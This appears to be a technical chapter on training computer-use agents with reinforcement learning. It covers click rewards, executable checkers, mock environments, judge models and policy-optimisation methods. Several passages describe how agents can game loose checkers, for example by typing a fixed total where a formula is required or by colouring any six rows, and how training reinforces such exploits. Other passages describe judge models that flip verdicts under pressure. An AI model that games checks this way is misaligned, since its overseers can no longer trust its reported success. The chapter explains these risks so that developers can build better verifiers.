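| 50 pixels to the right (outside) | 0 | 0.23 | 0.977 | 0.46 |
| 50 pixels to the right, box widened to 180 pixels | 0 | 0.44 | 0.977 | 0.46 |
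| 400 pixels to the right | 0 | 0.00 | 0.818 | 0.00 |

The **hit-or-miss reward** R is 1 if the centre of the predicted box is inside the target, and 0 otherwise. This teaches exactly what the benchmarks measure, but the size of the box doesn't affect the reward. *GUI-G1* (Zhou, Dai et al., 2025) found that accuracy rose with this reward while the boxes shrank. Smaller boxes are harmless if the software only clicks the centre, but they matter if the box also determines how far to zoom in, as it does in GUI-C².

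The **overlap** reward, usually called IoU, is R = area of intersection / area of union of the predicted and target boxes. It teaches the agent to outline the target, but enlarging a misplaced box can increase the reward. In the table, widening a box whose centre misses the button raises the reward from 0.23 to 0.44, although the click still misses. Zhou and colleagues observed the same problem in training, where boxes grew and overlap improved while accuracy fell.

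They combined the two rewards and added a third that compares each edge of the box with the correct edge:

R = R_hit + 0.25 × R_IoU + 0.125 × R_box

The edge reward can't work alone because it is too high for inaccurate predictions. A prediction with all four edges off by a tenth of the screen still gets 0.9. When the team trained with this reward alone, the model failed to produce correctly formatted answers.

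**Distance from the centre.** The simplest form of this reward is R = 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the target's centre and D is the screen's diagonal. Eight misses at different distances get different advantages, so the agent can learn from a group even if every click misses. But this reward ignores the target's shape. In the table, a click 20 pixels below the centre misses the button but earns more than a click 38 pixels to the right, which hits it. Like a squared-error loss, the reward also gives the agent no reason to pick one of two identical buttons. Feizi and colleagues avoid the shape problem by measuring distance from the target's edge.

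**Gaussian.** Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replace the sharp edge with a bell curve, because people's clicks scatter around a target in roughly this way:

R_point = exp(−½ [(Δx/σx)² + (Δy/σy)²])

Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances from the centre. σx is half the target's width and σy half its height, so the same horizontal error lowers the reward less on a wide button than on a narrow one. This reward ranks the two clicks from the previous paragraph correctly, with 0.64 for the hit and 0.46 for the miss, but it still scores some misses higher than hits. A click just inside a corner gets about 0.37, while one just beyond the middle of an edge gets about 0.61.

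The full reward adds a second term for the size and position of the box. For each direction it multiplies

√(2σ_p σ_t / (σ_p² + σ_t²)) × exp(−Δ² / (4(σ_p² + σ_t²)))

where σ_p belongs to the predicted box and σ_t to the target. A box twice as large as the target in both directions gets 0.8 instead of 1, and so does one half as large. Oversized boxes gain much less than they do with the overlap reward. For the box centred 50 pixels to the right, widening it to 120 pixels raises the term only from 0.82 to 0.85, and widening it to 180 lowers it to 0.81.

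Tang and colleagues report 93.3% on ScreenSpot v2 with the Gaussian reward and 87.4% with a hit-or-miss reward. The base model scored 88.8% before this training, so hit-or-miss training made it worse, which suggests that something was wrong with that run. Liu and colleagues trained the same base model with a hit-or-miss reward and reached 92.5% on ScreenSpot v2 and 47.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where the model trained with the Gaussian reward scored 47.5%. They used less than half as many examples, though they went through them three times instead of once. The shape of the reward probably matters much less than Tang and colleagues' comparison implies.

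GUI-C² combines both ideas. A hit earns 0.6 and closeness to the target adds as much as 0.4, so any hit scores higher than any miss on this part of the reward. The agent also gains reward for each zoom that improves its click and loses reward for each zoom that worsens it.

### Results from five systems

All five systems start from Qwen2.5-VL, but in two different sizes.

| System | Base model size | Training examples | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) |
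|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-R1, Luo and colleagues | 3 billion | 3,000 | 25.2 or 30.2 |
| | 7 billion | 3,000 | 31.0 or 32.4 |
| GUI-G1, Zhou and colleagues | 3 billion | 17,000 | 37.1 |
| GUI-G², Tang and colleagues | 7 billion | About 100,000 | 47.5 |
| InfiGUI-G1, Liu and colleagues | 3 billion | 44,000 | 45.2 |
| | 7 billion | 44,000 | 51.9 |
| GUI-C², Li and colleagues | 3 billion | 4,624 | 46.4 |
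| | 7 billion | 4,824 | 50.8 |

GUI-G² and GUI-G1 differ in size as well as method, so the 10-point gap between them is weak evidence about their rewards. Only GUI-C² zooms in, and without zooming its smaller model scores 37.0%, almost the same as GUI-G1. The scores also depend on how teams run the test. Zhou and colleagues report 23.9% for the untrained 3-billion-parameter model, while Tang and colleagues report 16.1%. For GUI-R1's smaller model, Luo and colleagues' category scores average 25.2%, while Li and colleagues list 30.2%. The two scores for the larger model come from later papers.

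These systems learned a lot from very little data. Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter model on the same 3,000 examples with supervised learning, and it scored 13.8%, compared with 25.2% for reinforcement learning. The comparison isn't equal, though, because the supervised run went through the data once, while the reinforcement learning run went through it nine times, with several sampled answers per example each time. *GuirlVG* (2025) reports that a straightforward version of reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning under fair settings, and did better only after careful tuning.

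Supervised learning is competitive with reinforcement learning when there are enough good labels. GroundNext-3B scored 48.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone, higher than any 3-billion-parameter model in the table, although it took 700,000 examples. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) also argues that training with reinforcement learning alone gives up the substantial benefit of a supervised stage. Reinforcement learning is a good way for a team with few labels to improve a model that can already hit some targets, but supervised learning is probably the better starting point for a team with plenty of labels.

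### Reasoning before a click

Reinforcement learning made language models much better at mathematics by rewarding long written reasoning. Many grounding systems copied this style of reasoning, but the evidence that it helps them click accurately is weak.

Zhou and colleagues found that InfiGUI-R1, an earlier model that reasons before it answers, was less accurate on ScreenSpot when its reasoning was longer. That alone doesn't show that the reasoning caused the errors, because a difficult target could lead to both longer reasoning and a miss. Tang and colleagues' experiment is better evidence. They trained the same base model with and without reasoning, using the Gaussian reward both times. On ScreenSpot v2, it scored 88.7% with reasoning and 93.3% without. It used 130 tokens per answer with reasoning and 16 without. The two runs differed slightly in their rewards, because the reasoning version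 also received one for correct formatting.

The standard form of GRPO can make this worse. It divides each output's contribution by its length, so a miss with an advantage of −0.58 contributes −0.036 per token in a 16-token answer but only −0.004 in a 130-token answer. Long mistakes are therefore corrected less per token than short ones. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, wrong answers grew longer over training and right answers grew shorter. Dividing by a constant instead raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 82.3% to 83.2%, a gain too small to be sure of.

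Models can still score well when they reason first, as all the InfiGUI-G1 models do. The larger one has the highest score in the table above, but Liu and colleagues didn't test a version without reasoning, which might have scored even higher.

A likely explanation is that reasoning doesn't help an agent see where a button is, but it can help the agent work out which button the user means. Easy instructions such as "click Submit" only require locating the button. In a whole task, the agent has usually decided what to click before it produces the coordinates, so these results don't justify removing the planning thoughts from navigation.

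### Scoring recorded steps

The same method can train navigation on recorded trajectories, cut into steps as in behaviour cloning. For each step, the agent samples several thoughts and actions, and software scores each action against the recorded one. Luo and colleagues add up three rewards:

R_acc = R_type + R_point + R_text

R_type is 1 if the agent chose the recorded type of action, such as a click or a scroll. R_point is 1 if its click is inside the recorded element. R_text is 1 if the typed text has an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) above 0.5 against the recorded text. The agent also receives a reward for correct formatting.

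This method has two advantages over supervised fine-tuning. A click anywhere inside the target element counts as correct, and the recording doesn't need written thoughts, because the agent writes its own and training reinforces those that lead to the recorded action. The method also keeps computing costs low, since no virtual machine has to run. Half of GUI-R1's 3,000 training examples are single steps taken from longer tasks.

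The text reward can give full credit to text with a serious error. If F1 compares words, an agent that types "Transfer 5000 to Anna" instead of "Transfer 500 to Anna" matches three words out of four and scores 0.75, which is enough for the full reward.

A bigger problem is that a recording contains only one way of doing the task. In the file-renaming example, the annotator right-clicked the file to open its menu. An agent could also click the file once and press F2 in the next step, which works equally well in many file managers but doesn't match the recording. If seven of the agent's eight attempts right-click and one uses the other route, that one gets an advantage of −2.65. The penalty on each such attempt grows as the valid alternative becomes rarer.

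With enough recordings, both routes will appear, but the reward still favours the more common one. Suppose 60% of annotators use the menu and 40% use F2, and the agent can't tell from the screen which one the annotator chose. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to choose the menu about 60% of the time. In step-wise reinforcement learning, the agent earns the most reward by always choosing the menu, so training pushes it towards giving up the other route. If the menu fails to open in an unfamiliar program, the agent is then less likely to try anything else. The agent also earns full reward for repeating mistakes in the recordings.

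The agent also never sees the results of its actions. If it deletes draft.txt instead of renaming it, it loses some reward for that step, but the next training example shows the annotator's screen, with the file still there. Deleting the file is penalized no more than clicking an empty part of the window, as long as both miss the recorded action in the same way. The agent gets no practice at noticing or repairing mistakes, and it gets no credit for a step that looks odd but makes the rest of the task easier. To learn these things, it has to act in software that responds to its actions, where the reward can no longer come from matching a recorded answer.

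## Where the reward comes from: environments, checkers and judge models

In working software, an agent's reward depends on the result of its attempt. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *CUA-Gym*, define a training task as a triple:

(t, s, r), with r(final state) between 0 and 1

Here t is the instruction. The starting state s includes the files, settings and open windows, and software must be able to restore it exactly. The reward function r inspects the computer after the attempt and returns a number. In the file-renaming example, s is a virtual machine with draft.txt in an open folder. The function r returns 1 if the folder no longer contains draft.txt but has a report.txt with the same contents, and 0 otherwise.

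The three parts have to match. If the setup script doesn't create draft.txt, every attempt fails. If r only checks that report.txt exists and the folder had one from the start, every attempt passes. In both cases all the attempts get the same reward, so the agent learns nothing from them.

Live websites make poor training environments. They require logins, limit visitors' requests and change from day to day, and developers can't read or reset their databases. GRPO needs several attempts from the same starting point, and CUA-Gym's training uses 16. If the task is to cancel an order in a real online shop and the first attempt succeeds, the other 15 have no order to cancel. An agent in training also clicks things it shouldn't, which on a live site can send a message or spend money.

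### A checker and the mistakes it makes

Most of these reward functions are executable checkers, programs that inspect files, settings or databases. Suppose a spreadsheet has the numbers 120, 80, 200 and 100 in cells B2 to B5, and the instruction is "Add a total in B6 that updates when the numbers change". A short checker might be:

```
sheet = load_workbook("budget.xlsx").active
reward = 1 if sheet["B6"].value == 500 else 0
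```

The first line opens the file with openpyxl, a Python library that many of CUA-Gym's checkers use. If the agent types 500 into B6, it gets the full reward, even though the total will never update. If it correctly enters =SUM(B2:B5), it gets no reward, because openpyxl by default returns a formula's text rather than its result.

Simple repairs fix only one of the two mistakes. If openpyxl is set to return the last computed result, the checker accepts the correct formula but still accepts the typed number. Comparing the text with "=SUM(B2:B5)" rejects the typed number but also rejects the valid formula =B2+B3+B4+B5. A better checker would change one of the four numbers, recalculate the sheet and test whether B6 changes by the same amount. It would also compare the rest of the sheet with the original, since otherwise an agent that deleted a column of notes would still get the full reward.

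The CUA-Gym team's published checkers contain the same kinds of mistake. In one task, the agent must copy 50 expenses in six currencies from a PDF into a spreadsheet, recalculate the dollar amounts and mark the rows that are wrong. Two parts of this task's checker together account for 35% of the reward.

| Requirement | What the checker tests | A wrong result it accepts | A right result it rejects |
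|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply each local amount (column D) by its exchange rate (column F) | At least 45 cells in the new column contain a formula with "*" | =D2*G2, which uses the wrong column | =PRODUCT(D2,F2) |
| Fill the rows that are off by more than a cent with yellow | Exactly six rows have a yellow fill | Any six yellow rows | A conditional formatting rule, which colours the right rows on the screen but isn't stored as their fill |

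Human authors make such mistakes too, as the roughly 300 corrections to OSWorld's instructions and checkers show. A loose test does little harm until an attempt exploits it, but training then reinforces that attempt.

### How CUA-Gym writes its tasks

Writing one task with its setup and checker takes an expert hours, so CUA-Gym gives the work to coding agents. If a single agent did all of it, it would tend to write a checker that looks for traces of its own setup script instead of testing whether the task was done. The team therefore divides the work:

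1. A language model writes the instruction and lists the files and application states it requires. It draws on a tree of each program's features, which has 147 end points for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc alone.
2. An agent called the Generator writes two scripts. One builds the starting state on one virtual machine, and the other builds the finished state on a second machine.
3. An agent called the Discriminator writes the checker. It has the instruction and can inspect both machines, but it has no access to the Generator's scripts.
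4. A third agent runs everything. It accepts the task if both scripts work, the starting state scores 0, the finished state scores 1 and the checker contains no forbidden shortcuts, such as giving credit just because a file exists.
5. If a test fails, the Discriminator reports the problem and the agents try again, for up to five rounds.

In one example, the task was to store an optimistic and a pessimistic budget scenario in a workbook. The Generator gave both scenarios the pessimistic numbers, so its "finished" state scored only 0.65. The Discriminator reported which values were wrong, and the second round passed.

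This procedure catches broken setups and checkers that test nothing. It is weaker against checkers that accept some wrong results or reject some correct ones, because it scores only the untouched machine and the Generator's finished solution. The expense checker passes because the untouched machine has no spreadsheet and the Generator's spreadsheet has "*" formulas and six yellow rows. The errors in the table involve states that the Generator didn't build. The procedure would probably catch more of them if it also scored near misses, such as a finished workbook with the wrong six rows coloured, and correct solutions built in a different way.

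Several language models from different developers then voted on whether each task was clear, consistent and hard to cheat on, which removed about 3,100 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted the rest, and another 1,278 were removed because it couldn't solve them or they were too easy. CUA-Gym kept 32,112 tasks, about 88% of the total before filtering. To test the checker, a judge model also scored Claude's attempts from the final screenshot. If its scores differed too much from the checker's on average, the checker was sent back for revision.

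CUA-Gym's second filter removes every task that Claude never solves, even if the task is possible but too hard for Claude. Like Tencent's selection of successful trajectories, this favours tasks that agents can already do.

### Mock web applications

CUA-Gym has 110 environments, consisting of 16 ordinary desktop programs and 94 mock web applications. A mock is a working imitation of a product such as Slack, Gmail or Jira, with the same general layout and main features but no login and no connection to the real service. The team used US data on occupations and Anthropic's data on software use to choose which products to imitate.

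Coding agents also write the mocks. One researches the product and writes a specification, a second programs the application, and a third clicks through every element in a browser and reports what doesn't work. The last two repeat their steps until no serious faults remain. The average mock has about 6,100 lines of code and 15 pages.

The mocks are useful for training because they have a small interface that the agent doesn't use. Through it, a setup script can load any starting state, so the same mail application can open with an empty inbox for one task and a large backlog for another. After the attempt, the checker requests a list of everything that changed. If the task was to rename a chat channel to "engineering", the checker looks for that change in the list without having to read the screen. Each attempt has its own session, so thousands of attempts can run on one mock at once without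 affecting each other.

The mocks don't reproduce the slow connections, expired sessions, rate limits and rare server errors of real sites, so an agent trained on them doesn't practise dealing with these problems. The mocks also supply a smaller share of the training than their number suggests. Judging by the task categories, only about 14% of CUA-Gym's tasks use one, while 84% involve spreadsheets, documents, presentations, software engineering or system administration (some tasks count in both groups).

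### Does a wider pool of environments help?

CUA-Gym tested this with supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning for every setting would have cost too much. It trained the same 35-billion-parameter model on three selections of successful trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Selection | Environments | Trajectories per environment | Total trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
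| Middle | 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| Broad | 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

Going from 10 to 80 environments with the same amount of data modestly improved the score on OSWorld-Verified. Doubling the data across the 80 environments improved it much more.

The team concludes that more trajectories can't substitute for more environments, but the experiment doesn't establish this because it has no run with 10 environments and 6,000 trajectories. Such a run might have improved the agent as much as the broad selection did, or the extra trajectories might have added little because they repeated what the agent already knew. The test may also understate the value of variety, since the environments were web mocks and OSWorld-Verified consists mainly of desktop tasks. For now, there is better evidence for collecting more data than for building more applications.

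The team tested the effect of the number of tasks with reinforcement learning, training the model from the same starting point on about 1,400, 3,000 and 12,000 tasks. The largest set gave the highest peak score. But each of the team's largest runs used only one random seed, so some of the differences between runs could be chance.

### Longer tasks

*Qwen-CUA* builds on CUA-Gym's design and has about 40,000 tasks in three classes. Some teach the agent to operate a particular program. Others leave out information that a simulated user provides only when the agent asks. The final state still determines the reward, so asking a question is rewarded only if it leads to the right result.

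The third class consists of long workflows that the developers build in phases. For example, the agent might have to save a month's invoices from its email, enter the amounts in a spreadsheet and post the total in a team chat. Each of these phases has its own checker. When a state passes the first phase's checker, software saves it as the starting state for building and testing the second phase. The agent later trains on the whole workflow.

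Testing each phase separately makes faults much easier to find. If a trial agent completes each of the three phases half the time, it completes the whole workflow in only one of eight attempts, and a failed attempt may not show whether a phase is impossible or just hard. However, the separate tests of later phases start from a correct saved state. In a full run, the agent might have saved the invoices under other names or left a window open, and a checker written for the saved state may not handle those differences.

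Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*, create long tasks by building up a computer's history before writing any instructions. Their system, WildAWM, invents a person with a job, contacts and ongoing projects, then has a coding agent simulate that person's computer day by day. Each day adds messages, orders and files. By the last day, the average computer has about 50 local files and 172,000 database records. Every task requires the computer-use agent to work with the screen, the command line and external services that it calls as tools.

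In one task, a technician needs a surge protector for a sports bar's display wall. The agent has to find the client's approval in an old chat, compare an inventory with a parts list and a PDF, put the right product in a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Two products have identical specifications, and only their photographs show which one the user described. Four scripts check the list, the cart, the note and the message.

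WildAWM tests each task with six trial attempts by varied combinations of models and agent software. Three of the attempts get a hint. The task has to pass five tests, which the team calls gates:

- The checker and two judge models agree on all six attempts.
- The checker rejects the untouched starting state.
- At least one attempt succeeds.
- At least one of the three attempts without a hint fails.
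- A judge model that is told the opposite of the checker's verdict investigates again and still reaches the checker's verdict.

The last gate exists because language models tend to agree with whatever they are told. A judge model that changes its verdict under pressure can't reliably identify when a checker needs correcting.

This process produced only 341 tasks, and the generating model read an average of about 70 million tokens for each. GPT-6 Astra solves about 60% of them in one attempt. To find out what each gate contributes, the team removed one gate at a time, generated new training data and fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on it.

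| Training data | Average over four tests (%) | OSWorld-Verified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 22.3 | 18.2 |
| All five gates | 31.9 | 17.2 |
| Without the agreement gate | 22.6 | 19.6 |
| Without the starting-state gate | 24.1 | 17.7 |
| Without the difficulty gate | 26.4 | 16.5 |
| Without the opposite-verdict gate | 27.9 | 24.1 |
| Without the solvability gate | 29.3 | 12.1 |

The averages suggest that verifying the checker is worthwhile, but they overstate the benefit of using all five gates. Much of the difference comes from one of the four tests, which consists of 33 tasks that WildAWM made with all five gates. On OSWorld-Verified, which other people built, three of the five reduced versions did better than the full one. The training sets were small, so many of these differences could be noise.

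WildAWM's final agents trained on 100 demonstrations by the open model GLM-5.2, and then with reinforcement learning on 208 tasks. The 35-billion-parameter agent gained an average of 10.6 points over eight outside benchmarks, and its score on OSWorld-Verified rose from 33.2% to 49.2%. The gain is large for so few tasks, but part of it probably came from practice with the agent software. CUA-Gym reports that an older model of the same size, using different agent software, scored 54.5% on the same benchmark before CUA-Gym's training, so WildAWM's setup seems to have lowered its base model's score.

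### How much credit for unfinished work

A checker with several parts can give partial credit, and developers disagree about how much it should give. In CUA-Gym's expense task, an agent that does everything except the chart gets 0.85. WildAWM's reward for an attempt is

R = min(1, V + (0.1 / N) × Σ vᵢ)

where vᵢ is 1 if the i-th of N checks passes, and V is 1 only if all of them pass. An attempt that passes three out of four checks gets 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.075, while a complete one gets 1.

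Partial credit lets the agent learn from a task that it can't yet finish. Suppose four attempts fail with rewards of 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.075. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the best attempt gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it were the only success among the four. The small weight of 0.1 therefore doesn't weaken partial credit when every attempt fails, but when some succeed, it keeps the rewards for unfinished attempts far below those for successful ones. Removing partial credit lowered WildAWM's average over the eight benchmarks by 2.3 points.

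CUA-Gym's larger partial rewards are riskier because an agent can get most of the reward on many tasks without finishing any of them. Its training also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a missing chart lowers an attempt's advantage by only 0.15. This difference may be too small to train the agent to finish difficult last steps.

### Judge models

Many tasks have outcomes that a program can't test. A checker can count the slides in a presentation, but it can't easily test whether they explain a budget clearly. On a live website, it may not have access to the site's data. In these cases, developers use a judge model to estimate whether the agent completed the task.

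Some judges only read a record of the attempt, usually the instruction, the actions and some screenshots. Others are agents that can open files, query databases or run commands on the machine. In the expense task, a judge that looks at the final screenshot can recognise rows turned yellow by a conditional formatting rule, which the checker can't detect. But it can't see rows that are off the screen, and cells display results rather than formulas. A judge that opens the workbook can read all 50 formulas and recalculate them, but it needs many more steps.

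ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 serves as its own judge on tasks without a checker. It receives the last five screenshots of an attempt and estimates whether the attempt succeeded. An early mistake, such as deleting the wrong email, may therefore not appear in any image it sees. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, its verdicts reached an F1 score of 83.8, with many false positives. For a judge, F1 combines precision P, the share of passed attempts that really succeeded, with recall Q, the share of real successes that it passed:

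F1 = 2PQ / (P + Q)

For example, a judge with 78% precision and 91% recall would have an F1 of 84%, and 22% of the attempts it passed would be failures.

An F1 score measured on one set of attempts can also be misleading about another. If a judge passes 90% of successful attempts and 10% of failed ones, the share of its rewards that go to successful attempts depends on how often the agent succeeds.

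| Agent's real success rate | Share of passed attempts that really succeeded |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 8% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but hard tasks produce so many failures that the ones it passes by mistake outnumber the real successes. GRPO makes this worse. If eight attempts all fail and the judge passes one, that failure gets an advantage of +2.65, the highest possible in a group of eight. If the judge had correctly failed all eight, the group would have had no effect on the agent.

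Reports differ on how much this harms training. According to CUA-Gym, the earlier ZeroGUI found that false positives from a judge destabilised reinforcement learning. ByteDance still trained UI-TARS-2 with its judge, and the agent improved. Both results are possible because a failed attempt can contain many useful steps, and false positives do less harm when the agent already succeeds fairly often. A team that relies on a judge should probably start with moderately difficult tasks and have people check a sample of the passed attempts during training.

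### Measured agreement between checkers and judges

WildAWM compares its checkers with three judge models that can inspect the machine, using 100 randomly chosen attempts. The last two columns treat the judge's verdict as correct.

| Judge | Same verdict as the checker (%) | Checker's passes that the judge confirmed (%) | Judge's passes that the checker also passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 95 | 98 | 93 |
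| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92 | 85 | 98 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 92 | 98 | 88 |
| Majority of the judges | 95 | 98 | 93 |

For the judges' majority verdict, these percentages correspond to roughly one attempt that only the checker passed and four that only the judges passed. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90. The checkers look slightly too strict compared with the majority verdict, although GPT-5.6 Sol's verdicts suggest they are too lenient. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 gave the same verdict on only 89% of the attempts, so each agreed with the checker more often than with the other.

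The high agreement between checkers and judges is partly a result of how WildAWM selects tasks. It accepts a task only if the checker and judge models agree on all six trial attempts, and it revises the checker when they don't. GLM-5.2 also wrote the checkers and was one of those judges. The comparison has no human labels, so it can't reveal mistakes that the checkers and all the judges share. It does show that these checkers can replace much more expensive judges on the tasks that passed this selection, but it provides little evidence about checkers not tested this way.

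### Choosing between them

| | Executable checker | Judge that reads the record | Judge that inspects the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Results that a program can read and the author can define | Almost any task, if the evidence appears in the record | Almost any task on a machine it can access |
| Cost | High for each new task, very low for each attempt | Low for each new task, moderate for each attempt | Low for each new task, high for each attempt |
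| Typical false positive | A loose test, such as any six yellow rows | A success message on the screen although nothing was saved | Stopping before it examines the faulty part |
| Typical false negative | A correct result in an unexpected form | Evidence that is off the screen or in an omitted screenshot | Misreading the instruction or adding a requirement |

A large training run includes so many attempts that judging each one must take little time and compute. CUA-Gym's settings specify 1,000 updates, each with 128 tasks and 16 attempts per task, which requires about two million verdicts. A checker can produce each verdict in seconds without using a model. WildAWM treats an inspecting judge as too resource-intensive for this, so it uses one only while creating tasks and relies on the checker for the reward in training.

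Over a long training run, a checker makes the same mistake every time, so the mistake is easy to find and correct, but an agent can also learn to depend on it. A judge may give different verdicts on identical attempts, which adds noise, and it can also have consistent blind spots. Using several judges from different developers reduces the noise but not the blind spots they share.

For tasks with a readable final state, a checker is a better source of reward than a judge model, provided that the checker's author has tested it on more than one correct solution and on some plausible wrong ones. Judge models are good for finding such test cases, and they are often the only option for open-ended tasks. A judge that reads the whole attempt can also detect mistakes that the agent later undid. If an agent deletes a folder and then rebuilds the same files, even a perfect checker of the final state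 gives it the same reward as an agent that never touched the folder.

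## Reinforcement learning over whole tasks

An executable checker returns one number after the agent's last action, and training has to use that number to work out which actions led to the result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts of 50 to 200 steps with no reward until the end.

### One score for every step

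Suppose the task is to export an open document as report.pdf, and four of eight attempts succeed. GRPO then gives every token of a successful attempt an advantage of +1 and every token of a failed one −1. The table shows one successful attempt and one failed one.

| Step | Attempt that succeeds | Advantage | Attempt that fails | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicks "Print" by mistake | +1 | Clicks "Export as PDF" | −1 |
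| 2 | Closes the print window | +1 | Selects the suggested file name | −1 |
| 3 | Clicks "Export as PDF" | +1 | Types "report.pdf" | −1 |
| 4 | Types "report.pdf" and presses Enter | +1 | Clicks "Cancel" instead of "Save" | −1 |
| 5 | Finished() | +1 | Finished() | −1 |

Training reinforces the mistaken click on "Print" and suppresses three good steps in the failed attempt. Amazon AGI Lab's *A practical recipe for training computer-use agents with RL* warns that penalizing every step in a failed attempt can destroy useful skills, such as navigation that was correct until a later mistake.

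Over many attempts, these errors partly cancel. Suppose that out of 16 attempts, eight start by clicking "Export as PDF" and six of them succeed, while the other eight start with "Print" and two succeed. The average advantage is then +0.5 for "Export as PDF" and −0.5 for "Print", so training favours the correct click. Smaller differences take far more data to detect. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 52%, the difference only becomes as large as the typical chance variation after about 1,250 attempts with the step and 1,250 without it.

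Long failures cause a further problem. Suppose one attempt succeeds in 5 steps and another fails after 15. Their average reward is 0.5, so the success contributes 5 × 0.5 = +2.5 and the failure 15 × −0.5 = −7.5. Training pushes down much more than it pushes up, including on actions that both attempts share. Tencent's *UI-Mate* corrects this by weighting the average by the number of steps:

mean = (5 × 1 + 15 × 0) / 20 = 0.25

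The success now contributes 5 × 0.75 = +3.75 and the failure 15 × −0.25 = −3.75. *ComputerRL* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a training framework from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, gets the same balance by treating all steps from all attempts at a task as one group. It also gives badly formatted actions no reward, even in successful attempts. Neither correction identifies which correctly formatted steps mattered.

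### PPO and the value model

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which ByteDance uses in the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, can give each token its own advantage. It maximises

J(θ) = E[min(ρₜAₜ, clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε_low, 1 + ε_high) · Aₜ)]

As in GRPO, ρₜ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. A token stops contributing to the gradient once ρₜ exceeds 1 + ε_high if Aₜ is positive, or once ρₜ falls below 1 − ε_low if Aₜ is negative. If an update has moved the token's probability in the wrong direction, the minimum keeps the unclipped term, so training can still correct it. The limits exist because old attempts are poor evidence about a policy that behaves very differently.

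The individual advantages come from a second network, the value model, which predicts the final reward from the situation so far. Let Vₜ be its prediction before step t. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount for delay, the change in the prediction is

δₜ = Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

After the last step, the actual reward replaces Vₜ₊₁. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up these changes, giving less weight to later ones:

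Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. Here is the failed attempt again, with plausible predictions and with steps in place of tokens.

| Step | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.5 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks "Export as PDF" | 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.07 | −0.50 |
| Selects the file name | 0.6 | 0.00 | −0.06 | −0.60 |
| Types "report.pdf" | 0.6 | +0.20 | −0.13 | −0.60 |
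| Clicks "Cancel" | 0.8 | −0.50 | −0.65 | −0.80 |
| Finished() | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |

With λ = 0, the advantage depends almost entirely on the value model, and in this example most of the negative advantage goes to "Cancel". With λ = 1, it depends on what actually happened afterwards, so every step in the failed attempt gets a negative advantage. A low λ therefore assigns credit more precisely if the value model's predictions are good, but misleadingly if they are bad.

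The predictions of ByteDance's first value models were often negatively correlated with the rewards. The team therefore trains the value model before RL begins. It generates attempts with a fixed policy and trains the value model on them with λ = 1 until its predictions are accurate. On browsing tasks, this pre-training gave higher rewards throughout the RL run.

The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* also describes setting λ separately for the value model and the policy. With λ = 0.95, for example, a change 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.6%. If the value model were trained with that setting, the final result of a long attempt would hardly affect the training signal for its early tokens.

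For the policy, λ depends on the sequence length l:

λ = 1 − 1/(0.05 × l)

This gives 0.98 for 1,000 tokens and 0.999 for 20,000. The weights in the GAE sum add up to about 0.05 × l, so each token's advantage depends mainly on the next 50 tokens in the short sequence and the next 1,000 in the long one. Rewards further away affect the advantage mainly through the value model's predictions.

ByteDance's last change raises the upper clipping limit while keeping the lower one small. With ε_high = 0.2, a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% before it stops contributing to the update, however well the attempt went. A higher limit lets rare but successful actions become more likely faster. The small lower limit keeps training from removing unlikely alternatives too quickly.

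### What GSPO and SAPO do to the ratio

Group-relative methods don't need a value model. They use one advantage for the whole attempt, and the newer ones mainly change how they handle the probability ratio.

For CUA-Gym, Wang and colleagues chose group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO). It replaces the separate token ratios with one ratio for the whole attempt:

ρ = (π_θ(τ) / π_old(τ))^(1/|τ|)

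Here τ is the attempt and |τ| is its length, so ρ is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Suppose an attempt has three tokens, with ratios of 1.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and a positive advantage. With ε = 0.2, GRPO would drop the first token and train on the other two. GSPO computes (1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8)^(1/3) ≈ 1.03 and keeps or drops all three together. GSPO can use a far narrower band because a geometric mean over thousands of tokens usually stays much closer to 1 than single ratios do.

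Soft adaptive policy optimisation (SAPO), the method in *Qwen-CUA*, keeps a ratio for each token but replaces the sharp limit with a gradual one. It multiplies the token's contribution to the update by

w = 4p(1 − p), with p = σ(T(ρ − 1))

σ is the same function as in DPO, and the temperature T sets how quickly the weight falls. T is 1.0 for positive advantages and 1.05 for the rest.

| Token's ratio | Weight with clipping (ε = 0.2, positive advantage) | Weight in SAPO (T = 1.0) |
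|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.07 |

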